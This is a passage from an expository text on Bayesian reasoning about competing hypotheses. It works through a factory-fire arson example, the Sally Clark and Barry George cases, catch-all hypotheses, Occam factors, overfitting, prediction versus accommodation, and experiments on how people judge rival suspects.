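The investigators can instead start from the broad class and update on each feature. A fifth of the arson fires were at failing firms, compared with a tenth of the accidents, which gives a Bayes factor of 2 for arson. Old wiring was present in a fifth of the arson fires and half of the accidents, which gives a factor of 0.4. Together they turn odds of 3 to 7 into 2.4 to 7, so the probability of arson is about 26%. This assumes that the two features are independent given arson and given an accident. With better records, the investigators would score the features for each suspect, because a failing firm gives its owner a motive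 but doesn't give one to a dismissed worker.

Each feature should count only once. An investigator who starts from the 46% base rate for failing firms and then treats the firm's losses as further evidence will reach 63%, which is too high because the 46% already accounts for the losses.

If the investigators are unsure which reference class to use, they can run the calculation with each. If the rest of the evidence favours arson by a factor of 10, the probability of arson is 63% with the lowest base rate and 90% with the highest. Arson is more likely than not either way, but the difference might matter a great deal to a criminal court.

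### The Sally Clark case

In November 1999 a jury convicted Sally Clark, an English solicitor, of murdering her baby sons Christopher and Harry, who had died in December 1996 and January 1998. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. A cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome, is an infant death that remains unexplained after investigation. Meadow got his figure by squaring 1 in 8,543, a study's estimate of the risk of cot death per birth when nobody in the household smoked, somebody earned a wage, and the mother was over 26.

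The statistician Philip Dawid criticised the figure in written evidence for Clark's first appeal. He argued in *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid* that squaring 1 in 8,543 is correct only if the second baby's risk stays the same after the first has died of cot death. Brothers share genes and a home, so one cot death makes it more likely that an unknown risk factor is present for both. The 1 in 8,543 was also uncertain, since it may have been based on as few as four deaths. By Dawid's rough reconstruction, the data also fitted a rate three times as high, and squaring that rate gives about 1 in 9 million.

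Dawid mainly objected that nobody had told the court how rare double murder is. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were later classed as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate, as Meadow had squared the cot death rate, gives 1 in 2.15 billion. If two cot deaths were too improbable to believe, two murders were as well. Since both babies had died, something very rare had happened, and the useful number was the ratio of the two explanations' probabilities.

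Dawid (2008), in *Statistics and the Law*, makes this comparison using the trial's own method. Starting rates of 1 in 2 billion for the murder hypothesis and 1 in 73 million for the cot death hypothesis give a 3.5% probability of guilt before any medical evidence, provided that murder and cot death are the only possible causes. If the medical signs were five times as probable after murder as after cot death, an invented figure that Dawid uses elsewhere as an illustration, the probability would rise to about 15%. Dawid calls both starting rates highly suspect and offers the calculation only to show the correct form of the argument.

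The two rates also belong to different reference classes, since the cot-death rate is for families like the Clarks and the murder rate is for the whole population. Joyce (2002), in *Beyond reasonable doubt*, objects that the prosecution adjusted for whatever made cot death less likely in the Clark family but not for whatever made murder less likely there. Joyce therefore uses rates for the whole population and drops the assumption of independence. The mathematician Ray Hill had estimated that siblings of cot-death victims face 10 to 22 times the average risk, or about 1 in 100, so two cot deaths should happen in about 1 in 130,000 families. For two murders, Joyce divides the annual rate of about 30 child killings in 650,000 births by ten to get 1 in 217,000, an estimate Joyce considers almost certainly too high. Joyce then rounds the cot-death figure to 1 in 100,000 and puts the probability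 of innocence above two thirds, though without the rounding it would be 63%.

Hill later estimated that a parent who has killed one baby has a 0.0078 chance of killing another. With an infant homicide rate of 1 in 21,700, two murders would happen in about 1 in 2.8 million families. Two cot deaths, at 1 in 130,000, are therefore about 21 times as probable as two murders.

In *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* (2007), the philosopher Neven Sesardic disputes almost every step. He argues that some recorded cot deaths are undetected murders. Cot deaths outnumber known infant homicides by about 16 to 1, so if only a tenth of them were murders, the true murder rate would more than double and the ratio would fall to 5.6 to 1. He also argues that squaring the murder rate is a much worse mistake than squaring the cot-death rate, because if the first death was an undetected murder, the next baby went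 home to a parent who had already killed. He therefore puts the chance of a second murder at 0.1, a figure implied by Joyce's calculation. He also cites several specialists who believe that a cot death does not raise the risk for later siblings. On these assumptions, two murders in a family are about 25 times as probable as two cot deaths, before the medical evidence is considered.

Most of the disagreement is about the risk of a second cot death and the risk of a second murder. The table varies these two risks and uses Sesardic's ratio of 5.6 to 1 for a single death throughout.

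| Chance of a second murder | Cot-death risk unchanged after the first | Risk four times as high | Risk of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Sesardic) | 25 to 1 for murder | 6.5 to 1 for murder | 1.8 to 1 for murder |
| 0.0078 (Hill) | 2 to 1 for murder | 2 to 1 for cot death | 7 to 1 for cot death |

Neither number is well known. Sesardic thinks the research supports at most a fourfold increase in cot-death risk, and objects that Hill's estimate of the probability of repeat murder came from a study of volunteers. But Joyce deliberately overestimated that probability at 0.1 to show that the case against Clark was weak even on assumptions that favoured the prosecution, and in Sesardic's calculation her figure favours his own conclusion.

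In *Repeat sudden unexpected and unexplained infant deaths* (2005), Carpenter, Waite and colleagues studied families in a programme that supports parents after a sudden unexpected infant death. They concluded that second deaths are mostly natural (reported by Newswise in *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes*). Sesardic replies that some families had opted out and that the researchers had counted some suspicious deaths as natural. Base rates alone therefore could not show whether Clark was guilty, though they do show that 1 in 73 million was nowhere near the probability of her innocence.

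The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in January 2003, mainly because the pathologist had not disclosed tests that found bacteria in Harry's body. In the court's judgment, *Clark, R v*, Lord Justice Kay (2003) added that the 1 in 73 million statistic very probably exaggerated the rarity of two such deaths, and that it should never have gone before the jury in the way it did. He also pointed out that the jury had to reach a separate verdict on each baby, and that the statistic was irrelevant if either death was not a cot death. One baby might have died naturally and the other not. The test results also suggested that Harry might have died of an infection, which is neither cot death nor murder. The calculations above do not assign a prior to any of these possibilities.

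### The catch-all

Adding a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed explanations is true makes any list exhaustive, but the catch-all's likelihood can almost never be calculated. Titelbaum gives the example of general relativity, which predicts definite experimental results, while the hypothesis that it is false predicts nothing in particular.

The catch-all is a bundle of hypotheses that nobody has described, so the investigator lacks the likelihood and weight for each member that averaging requires. The best-member rule doesn't help either, because there is always a conceivable hypothesis that makes the evidence certain.

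Leaving out the catch-all hypothesis gives it a prior of zero, so the percentages on an incomplete list are only upper limits. If the catch-all really has a posterior of 20%, the listed hypotheses share the other 80%, and an arson probability calculated as 81% should be 0.8 × 81%, or about 65%.

The missing share can be large even if the missing hypothesis looked negligible at the start. The fire investigators assumed that any arsonist acted alone. Suppose they now give a prior of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that the owner, the competitor and the worker conspired. A conspiracy might give each of the three clues a likelihood of 0.5. The product of these likelihoods is 0.125, a hundred times the product for any single suspect. The conspiracy's posterior probability is then 21%. Each of the three lone suspects falls from 27% to the same 21%, and the accident falls from 19% to 15%.

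This conspiracy is also the only hypothesis to which the factor of 1,000 from choosing the best suspect for each clue applies. The factor is legitimate here because the conspiracy has its own small prior rather than arson's 30%. That prior has to be the one the investigators would have given it before they saw the clues, which is hard to judge for a hypothesis thought of afterwards. Evidence also raised the probability of Jaynes's very defective box of widgets from a low prior, but Jaynes had listed that hypothesis before the test began.

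### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, propose a way to keep the catch-all without inventing numbers for it. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a kitchen that takes the required precautions and 20% in one that doesn't. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for a careless one. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, the careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as the careful one. But the result is very surprising even for a careless kitchen, and she begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive.

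In ordinary Bayesian reasoning she can't add this hypothesis. Her probabilities for the two kitchens already add up to 100%, and no evidence can raise a probability from zero. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the difficulty by giving the catch-all a prior above zero from the start, in one of two ways:

- In the "vocal" version, the catch-all's prior is an unknown number τ, and its likelihood is also unknown. The inspector multiplies each listed prior by 1 − τ. She can't calculate any posterior as a number, but the unknowns cancel when she divides one listed hypothesis by another, so she can still calculate the ratios.
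- In the "silent" version, she assigns the catch-all nothing and makes every statement conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true.

Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using the silent version until the list of hypotheses changes. When the inspector thinks that the strips might be contaminated, she switches to the vocal version, gives the new hypothesis part of the catch-all's prior, and calculates how probable the five positive results would be if it were true. The probabilities of the old hypotheses all shrink by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. If all three hypotheses have equal priors, contaminated strips end up 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

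Equal priors favour the new hypothesis too much, since contaminated strips are presumably much rarer than careless kitchens. If contaminated strips were a thousand times rarer, the odds in favour of the new hypothesis would be only about 3 to 1.

Shrinking all the old hypotheses in proportion can also go wrong when some of them form a bundle. Suppose the fire investigators discover a fourth suspect and take a 10% prior for this person from the catch-all. The old hypotheses each shrink by a tenth, so arson rises from 30% to 37% and the accident falls to 63%. This is reasonable if the 30% covered only the three named suspects. But if the 30% came from records of how often factory fires are arson, it already included the fourth suspect, whose share should come only from the other three.

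An open-minded inspector never gets an unconditional probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this, and say that their theory gives only beliefs that are conditional on the truth being on the list. Such beliefs are enough for choosing which hypothesis to investigate next, but a judge who has to decide whether arson is more probable than not also needs at least an upper limit on the catch-all's probability. If arson has a probability of 81% among the listed hypotheses, it remains more probable than not as long as the catch-all's posterior is below about 38%, even if none of the unlisted explanations involves arson.

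### Neutral evidence and the Barry George case

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses, so it doesn't need a catch-all for the unlisted ones. But if the two hypotheses are not exhaustive, it doesn't show whether either has become more probable. This is true of the shoemark that might be Fred's or Jane's, since someone else could have left it.

This problem arose in the English case of Barry George, whom a jury convicted in 2001 of shooting the television presenter Jill Dando. Part of the evidence was a single particle of firearm residue from his coat pocket. In 2007 the Court of Appeal heard that the particle was as likely to be there if he had not fired the gun as if he had. On that view the Bayes factor was 1 and the particle was neutral evidence, although the jury had heard it as support for the prosecution. The court quashed the conviction. The retrial excluded the particle, and in 2008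 the jury acquitted George.

A Bayes factor of 1 makes evidence irrelevant to a hypothesis only if the factor compares that hypothesis with its negation. In *When "Neutral" Evidence Still Has Probative Value*, Norman Fenton and colleagues (2014) found that the appeal judgment used pairs of hypotheses that were not always exhaustive, and that it moved between the question of where the particle came from and the question of whether George fired the gun. They concluded that the particle may not have been neutral.

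In a hypothetical case, a suspect may be the gunman, an innocent person who picked up stray gunshot residue, or an innocent person who was never near any.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of one particle | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunman | 20% | 0.01 | 65% |
| Innocent, exposed to residue | 10% | 0.01 | 33% |
| Innocent, not exposed | 70% | 0.0001 | 2% |

An expert who compares only the first two rows is right to report a Bayes factor of 1. Yet the particle more than triples the probability that the suspect is the gunman, because it nearly eliminates the third row. "Innocent" is a bundle of the last two rows, weighted one eighth and seven eighths, with an average likelihood of about 0.0013. The Bayes factor for guilt against innocence is therefore about 7.5.

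The same neutral comparison can also hide evidence of innocence. If the third row described an innocent person who often handled guns, with a likelihood of 0.05, the particle would lower the probability of guilt from 20% to about 5%. So the objection to the appeal court's reasoning is not evidence that George was guilty. If the expert's estimate for "had not fired the gun" averaged over every innocent way for a particle to reach the pocket, the two hypotheses were exhaustive and the court was right to treat the evidence as neutral.

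## Fitting a hypothesis to evidence already seen

A conspiracy of all three suspects fits the clues to the factory fire a hundred times better than any lone suspect does, but the investigators thought of it only after seeing the clues. Someone who is free to shape a hypothesis around the evidence can make it fit as closely as they like. If the hypothesis fits that evidence well but predicts new evidence badly, it is overfitted. Some statistical models match noisy data exactly and still predict well, so a perfect fit is not a fault in itself. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses this puzzle, which is known as benign overfitting. Overfitting does harm when the hypothesis fits accidental features of the evidence that won't recur.

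### A sequence fixed in advance

Someone tosses a coin 20 times and writes down the exact order of heads and tails. A fair coin produces that sequence with a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, the same as any other sequence of 20. The hypothesis that somebody fixed this exact sequence in advance has a likelihood of 1, which is more than a million times the likelihood of the fair coin.

The factor is correct, but it is no reason to suspect a trick, because someone could have written a matching hypothesis for any result. There are 1,048,576 such hypotheses, one for each possible sequence of 20 tosses, and together they form the bundle "somebody fixed the sequence". If they have equal weights, the bundle's average likelihood is 1 in 1,048,576, the same as the fair coin's. The tosses therefore move all the bundle's weight onto one member without changing the odds of a fixed sequence against a fair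 coin.

Equal weights are not always reasonable. If the coin had landed heads 20 times in a row, suspicion would be justified, because a cheat is much more likely to choose 20 heads than any particular irregular sequence. If one cheat in a hundred would choose 20 heads, the bundle's average likelihood is at least 0.01, and the evidence favors "somebody fixed the sequence" over the fair coin by more than 10,000 to 1. A hypothesis should be weighted by how probable it was within its bundle before the tosses, even if someone thought of it only afterwards.

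### The Occam factor

Most hypotheses can't be adjusted to fit the evidence as freely as that. Suppose the rival to the fair coin is a coin with some fixed bias, meaning its probability of landing heads. The bias that best fits 12 heads in 20 tosses is 0.6, which makes the sequence 1.5 times as probable as a fair coin does. But we chose 0.6 only because it fits the tosses. If the hypothesis is instead that the coin has some bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, its likelihood is the average over all those values. The fair coin then makes the sequence 2.5 times as probable as this hypothesis does.

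The bundle fits worse than a fair coin because most of the biases in it fit badly. Only biases between 0.5 and about 0.69 do better than a fair coin, and none of them makes the sequence more than 1.5 times as likely. The other four fifths of the range do worse. A coin with a bias of 0.9, for example, would produce this sequence about 340 times less often than a fair one.

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, splits the average likelihood into two parts:

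average likelihood ≈ likelihood of the best-fitting member × Occam factor

The Occam factor is named after Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. It is roughly the share of the hypothesis's prior range that remains plausible after the evidence. MacKay suggests picturing a hypothesis as a set of exclusive submodels, only one of which survives, so the Occam factor is 1 divided by the number of submodels. This picture is exact for the fixed sequences, where the factor is 1 in 1,048,576. For the biases the factor is 0.26, as if there had been about four distinguishable biases and the tosses had ruled out all but one.

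MacKay's example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One explanation is "add 4 to the previous number". Another is a cubic formula with fractional coefficients that gives exactly the same numbers but continues with −19.9. To find the average likelihoods, MacKay lets the starting number and the step in the first theory be any whole number from −50 to 50, and lets the coefficients in the second be any fraction with a numerator in that range and a denominator from 1 to 50. The data then have a probability of about 1 in 10,000 under the first theory and 2.5 in a trillion under the second. They therefore favor the simpler theory by about forty million to one, even if both theories have the same prior.

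The average likelihood can also be calculated one observation at a time, by multiplying together the probabilities that a hypothesis gives each observation in light of the earlier ones (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022, *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*). "Some bias, all equally likely" gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss and, after one head, 2/3 on the second. Each prediction uses only the tosses that came before it. The factors for the three clues to the fire, which shrank from 4 to 1.75 to 1.43, came from the same calculation.

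The size of the penalty depends on the range of biases that the hypothesis allows:

| Biases allowed, all equally likely | Factor against the fair coin |
|---|---|
| Only 0.6 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.31 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.97 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.40 |

After seeing the tosses, someone could pick the second row and call it a modest assumption. Someone who knew that real coins are rarely very lopsided might have chosen the third row beforehand, and would conclude that the tosses are almost neutral evidence.

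More evidence does not remove this dependence. If the coin lands heads 120 times in 200, the best-fitting bias beats the fair coin by 56 to 1, while "any bias from 0 to 1" beats it by 4.9 to 1 and "any bias from 0.4 to 0.8" by 12 to 1. The last two hypotheses lead to nearly the same estimate of the coin's bias, yet the second's factor is two and a half times the first's. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) notes that average likelihoods stay highly sensitive to the prior even when the data are strong, whereas estimates do not. MacKay accepts this because no inference is possible without assumptions. The direction of the penalty is more robust than its size, since a hypothesis that spreads its probability over more possible results assigns less to the one that occurs.

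### Overfitting a bundle

Switching to whichever suspect best fits each clue, the mistake that gave arson a factor of 1,000, is overfitting at the level of the bundle. Choosing one of three suspects for each of three clues allows 27 combinations, and only three of them keep the same culprit throughout. Averaging the suspects afresh for each clue is equivalent to averaging over all 27, which gives the factor of 64. That method applies an Occam penalty, but to the wrong bundle, because the other 24 combinations change the culprit between clues.

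Switching hypotheses to fit the evidence also means making no prediction. Suppose the police are about to test the suspects' clothes for petrol. The hypothesis that the owner did it makes petrol more probable on the owner's clothes than on anyone else's. A person who will blame whichever suspect the test points to has not predicted who that will be.

Adding details to a single member has a similar effect. Suppose the competitor's van has a likelihood of 0.05 if the owner is guilty. Someone defending the owner's guilt suggests that the owner borrowed the van to frame the competitor, which raises the likelihood to 0.9. But perhaps only one guilty owner in a hundred would do this. Averaged over guilty owners who would and wouldn't, the likelihood is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.059, so the van still fits poorly with the owner's guilt.

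The detail does become more believable, rising from 1% to 15% of the owner's probability. It would become more probable than the plain version only if the gain in fit, here a factor of 18, exceeded the odds against the detail, here 99 to 1. Chemists once made a worse trade of plausibility for fit. They believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and when they found that some things gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This made the theory fit again, but chemists had no other reason to believe that any substance has negative weight.

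### Choosing the evidence

An investigator can also keep the hypothesis fixed and fit the evidence to it. Suppose the fire investigators run twenty checks on each of the three suspects, covering phone records, debts, travel and so on. Each check turns up something suspicious about 5% of innocent people and 10% of guilty ones. The investigators find one suspicious thing about each suspect.

Each suspicious finding, reported alone, is twice as probable if that suspect is guilty, so the factor for arson is 2. But the other 19 checks on each suspect found nothing, and each clean check is slightly less probable if the suspect is guilty (0.90 against 0.95). The 19 clean checks together contribute a factor of 0.36, so the factor for the full record is 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, which is evidence against arson, provided that the checks are independent given each hypothesis. If everybody is innocent, the expected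 number of suspicious findings in 60 checks is three, the same as the number found.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a case that the statistician Leslie Kish discussed in 1959. Researchers had compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting and adjustment to school. They found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance.

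Chance findings are harder to count when nobody kept a list of the checks. Suppose ten firms stood to gain from the fire, and the investigators noticed the competitor only because its van was near the factory. They would also have noticed a van from any of the other nine. "A business rival did it" is then a bundle of ten hypotheses, one for each firm. The likelihood of seeing this particular van is 0.5 if its owner set the fire and 0.05 if another firm did, so the average across the bundle is (0.5 + 9 × 0.05) ÷ 10 = 0.095. That is 1.9 times its likelihood if the fire was an accident, whereas the hypothesis that this competitor did it gives ten times. The alleged coincidences in the argument over the origin of Covid-19 raise the same question of what else people could have noticed.

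Investigators can also count the van twice by accident. If the ten firms share a prior of 10% equally, the competitor starts at 1%, and multiplying its odds by ten for the van raises this to 9%. But the investigators may feel that the competitor deserves a prior of 10% because its van was there. If they then multiply the odds by ten for the van, they reach 53%.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long disputed whether it matters if a hypothesis was formed before or after the evidence was seen. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis accommodates evidence if someone designed it to fit that evidence, and predicts the evidence if it fits without having been designed to. A prediction in this sense can concern facts that were already known. Astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein,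 but he apparently did not use it to build general relativity, so the theory predicted it.

On the most extreme view, evidence never supports a hypothesis that someone built to fit it. Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that facts used this way "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". In Colin Howson's counterexample, someone draws many tickets from an urn of black and white ones, putting each back before drawing the next, and proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share in the sample. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though the person built it to fit them.

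John Worrall's account explains why Giere's view is appealing and why it fails. Many theories have a core and some adjustable quantities. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of a sodium lamp's light, so physicists calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark fringes the light makes after passing through two slits. Used this way, the pattern gives the wave theory itself no support, and it supports that particular wavelength only if there is independent support for the wave theory. Similarly, the 12 heads favour a bias of 0.6 over 0.9 if the coin is biased at all, but they don't favour a biased coin over a fair one.

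There are still cases in which prediction seems to matter by itself. In Patrick Maher's example, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another person writes down all 100 results beforehand, also with heads for the hundredth, and gets the first 99 right. Almost anyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. Maher's explanation is that the second person very probably has a reliable method. The chance of guessing 99 fair tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so even if only one person in a billion could foresee tosses, a method would be a far better explanation than luck. Marc Lange changes the example so that the tosses strictly alternate heads and tails. The second person's advantage then nearly vanishes, because anyone can see the pattern.

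Bayesians argue that prediction deserves no extra credit, because the probability of a hypothesis depends on its prior and its likelihood, and neither depends on when the hypothesis was proposed. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary". A hypothesis proposed before the evidence usually has some other ground in its favour, and so a higher prior. Howson added an argument that amounts to the Occam factor. If two theories are equally probable and one needs an adjustable quantity to match the evidence, the adjusted version is only a part of that theory, so it begins with a lower prior than the other theory.

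Maher's example is compatible with this reply, because a correct forecast is also evidence, and it has a likelihood under both "this person has a method" and "this person was lucky". Two people who knew the same facts, including how each hypothesis arose, could still agree on its probability. Most philosophers who favour prediction now defend only a weak version, in which prediction is a sign of some other merit.

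In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) treat avoiding overfitting as the merit that matters. They imagine Penny Predictor, who builds a theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who builds hers on all of it. To judge the risk of overfitting, they use Hirotugu Akaike's score, which is the natural logarithm of the likelihood of a theory's best-fitting member, minus 1 for each adjustable quantity. The score estimates how accurately a theory will predict, and it needs no prior. With 12 heads in 20 tosses, a theory with an adjustable bias gains 0.4 in fit over the fair-coin theory but loses 1 for the adjustable quantity, so the fair coin should predict better. With 120 heads in 200, it gains 4 and loses 1, so the adjustable bias scores higher.

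If we can calculate both theories' scores, it doesn't matter who predicted what. If we don't know what the theories are or how Penny and Annie built them, Penny's success is evidence that her theory is better. A juror who hears an expert's finished account of a fire, with no record of the versions the expert abandoned, is in this second situation.

### Alternatives made to measure

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks that priors and likelihoods leave out something essential. In her blog post *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, she objects that it is too easy to construct a hypothesis with the highest possible likelihood. Her example comes from Royall, who defended the law of likelihood. Somebody shuffles a deck, turns over the top card, and finds the ace of diamonds. Under the law, this supports the hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds 52 times more strongly than the hypothesis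 that the deck is ordinary. Any other card would have given the same advantage to a deck made up entirely of that card.

Royall accepted that the card is evidence for the trick deck and argued that anyone who remains unconvinced simply had a low prior for it. A Bayesian can go further and score all 52 possible trick decks as a bundle. With equal weights, the bundle does no better than the ordinary deck, just as the fixed sequences did no better than the fair coin.

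Mayo is not satisfied with a remedy that relies on priors. Suppose a drug shows no overall effect, and the researcher searches through subgroups of patients until the drug seems to work in one. The hypothesis that the drug works in this subgroup may be plausible, and its prior and likelihood are the same as if the researcher had named the subgroup in advance. Mayo's objection is that the search makes the test less severe. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false, and a search through many subgroups will probably find something even if the drug is useless. Relying on priors also leaves the correction to the researcher, who is the person most likely to favour the hypothesis.

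Part of this objection disappears once the evidence includes the search that led to the hypothesis. If there were 20 subgroups, a reader who hears only about the best one has learned that the best of 20 looked impressive. If the drug does nothing and the subgroups are independent, at least one will pass the usual 5% test 64% of the time, so scoring the finding as if it had a 5% chance uses the wrong likelihood.

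The disagreement remains even when the reader can see all 20 results. A Bayesian then reaches the same probability for the subgroup whether or not the researcher named it first, while Mayo still regards the test as weaker if the researcher did not. The Bayesian probability is right if the prior is the one the researcher would have given before seeing the data. Mayo worries that in practice people rarely know what that prior would have been, and that the formula offers no way to detect a prior somebody has adjusted to suit the result.

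### Benefits of looking first

In *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, Chen (2025) defends looking at the evidence before theorising, using a model of researchers who want to find one good idea, such as an investment strategy. One simulation has 100 ideas whose true quality varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and measurement errors of the same size. On average, the idea that measures best appears to have a quality of about 3.5 but really has about 1.8, while an idea chosen without looking averages zero. Researchers who look first therefore overestimate the quality of the idea they pick, but it is still much better on average than one chosen without looking.

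The model becomes less one-sided when theories differ in quality. Making theorists commit themselves beforehand exposes the bad ones, who could otherwise search the data for a theory that fits, while letting them look first allows the good ones to improve their ideas. Chen proves that theorising afterwards is better exactly when the second effect is larger, and argues that this is now usual in economics, where datasets are enormous and theory is mature. The argument draws on Chen's earlier study with two colleagues, which found that trading strategies from peer-reviewed papers did no better after publication than strategies mined from data. That result concerns the stock market, where a bad choice can be corrected using the new data that arrive every day, whereas an arson inquiry has one fire and few clues. Looking first may still be the best way to find the leading suspect, but it will make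 the suspect's fit with the clues look better than it should.

Dellsén argues that accommodation has a different advantage, because nobody can have faked the evidence to suit a hypothesis that did not yet exist. Andrew Wakefield, who claimed that a vaccine caused autism, altered and left out data to fit the claim. People can also deceive themselves. After the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation called N-rays in 1903, more than 40 scientists reported seeing its effects, though N-rays do not exist. For the same reason, a witness who reported the competitor's van before anybody suspected the competitor is more credible than one who remembered it later. Dellsén treats this as one advantage among others, and the risk of overfitting may outweigh it.

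### Checks against overfitting

The most direct check is to hold back some evidence while constructing the hypothesis. Someone who claims to have found the rule behind 20 tosses of a fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of predicting the next ten correctly. In the fire example, one investigator could work out the suspects' weights from the insurance, and a colleague could then score arson on the van and the key card, which together give a factor of 2.5.

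A score on held-back evidence does not replace the score on all the evidence, which is 10 for the fire. Lotfi and colleagues distinguish how well a hypothesis predicted everything from the start, including the early evidence needed to settle on one of its members, from how well it will predict from now on. The average likelihood measures the first. A conditional version, which scores only the later evidence, better measures the second. After 12 heads in 20 tosses, the hypothesis of an unknown bias has a lower average likelihood than the fair-coin hypothesis, but it now gives the next toss a 59% chance of heads. If the coin's true bias is 0.6, that is a better forecast than the fair coin's 50%.

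Presenting a hypothesis formed after the results as if it had come first is known as HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known". *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out that researchers may do this unintentionally, because of hindsight or a wish to be right. Many sciences use preregistration to address this. Investigators make a public, dated record of their hypotheses and planned analysis before they look at the evidence.

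A useful record gives the likelihood of every possible result, including the disappointing ones. Before opening the owner's bank records, the investigators might write that a large cash withdrawal has a probability of 0.4 if the owner set the fire and 0.1 if not. This commits them to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 for finding no withdrawal, a result that would lower the odds that the owner set the fire by a third. Without these written probabilities, they could easily treat either result as evidence against the owner, explaining the lack of a withdrawal as a sign of cunning.

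Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, sees less value in such records. Rubin grants that they help readers judge severity in Mayo's sense, which depends on how the researcher ran the test. But Rubin argues that if researchers may depart from the plan when the data seem to require it, readers cannot tell how often the procedure would mislead. Karl Popper measured severity by how much more probable the evidence is given the hypothesis and background knowledge than given background knowledge alone. A dated plan changes neither this ratio nor a Bayes factor. However, the likelihoods in an arson inquiry are people's estimates, and a record made beforehand keeps the result from influencing them.

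Priors need the same protection, so investigators can list the hypotheses and set the priors before they examine the clues, or ask someone who has not heard the clues to do it. If they think of a hypothesis after seeing the clues, they can ask what other hypotheses they would have invented had the evidence been different, and divide the prior among them all, as with the 52 trick decks. They can also report how the conclusion changes with the prior. For example, the conspiracy of all three suspects reached a probability of 21% from a prior of 1 in 1,000, but would reach only 2.6% from a prior of 1 in 10,000.

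## How people reason about rival hypotheses

An investigator who follows these rules must treat the hypotheses as a set, so that when one loses probability, the others gain it. Psychologists have tested whether people do this without training. In many experiments, people judged each hypothesis mostly on its own, or moved probability only among hypotheses that seemed alike.

### One suspect at a time

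In 1985 Lori Robinson and Reid Hastie gave people short murder mysteries and asked them to rate each suspect's probability of guilt after every clue. People tended to change only the rating of the suspect whom the clue concerned. They often did this even when a clue cleared a suspect completely. Karl Teigen had found in 1983 that people's probabilities for a list of mutually exclusive alternatives regularly add up to more than 100%.

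People who give such ratings might understand that the suspects compete but not know the rules of probability. Or they might think about each suspect separately. To find out which, Van Wallendael (Robinson's later name) and Hastie ran three more experiments, reported in *Tracing the footsteps of Sherlock Holmes* (1990). They compared three accounts of what happens in a solver's mind when a clue clears suspect A and leaves B, C and D.

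On the Bayesian account, the suspects share 100%, so A's share passes to the others in proportion to what they already had.

Another account uses Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, which Heckerman's team had adapted for diagnosing lymph node diseases. In this theory, people can place belief on a group of suspects without dividing it among the members. Suppose there are four suspects, A to D, and a solver places 0.2 of her belief on B, 0.3 on "A or B", and 0.5 on "one of the four". If a clue clears A, the 0.3 passes to B alone, and her belief in B rises to 0.5. But if the clue had come at the start, when all her belief rested on "one of the four", that belief would have moved to "B, C or D", and her belief in each single suspect would have stayed at zero. A solver may therefore leave her ratings of the other suspects unchanged when one is cleared, even though she understands that the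 suspects compete.

Van Wallendael and Hastie call the last account the independence hypothesis. Each suspect has a separate balance of points for and against, and clearing A changes nothing for B, C or D.

Unchanged ratings fit both Shafer's theory and the independence hypothesis, so the researchers also counted how many clues people wanted. If clearing a suspect brings people closer to an answer, they should need fewer clues about the remaining suspects.

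In the first experiment, 40 students read about a murdered banker and three or four suspects, exactly one of whom was guilty. They requested clues one at a time, rated every suspect after each clue, and stopped when they felt reasonably certain. Half of them first received a news flash that gave one suspect an airtight alibi. These students then requested 2.37 clues about each remaining suspect, while the others requested 1.99 about the same suspects, which is not a significant difference.

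The students changed at least one rating after 189 of the clues. After 35% of these clues, they changed only the rating of the suspect the clue concerned. After another 13%, they raised several ratings without lowering any, or lowered several without raising any. If they had kept the total at 100%, the change in the rating of the suspect the clue concerned would have had a correlation of −1 with the combined change in the other ratings. The actual correlations were between −0.06 and −0.42. Students fairly often named a culprit they rated at 90% while rating another suspect at 80% or 85%.

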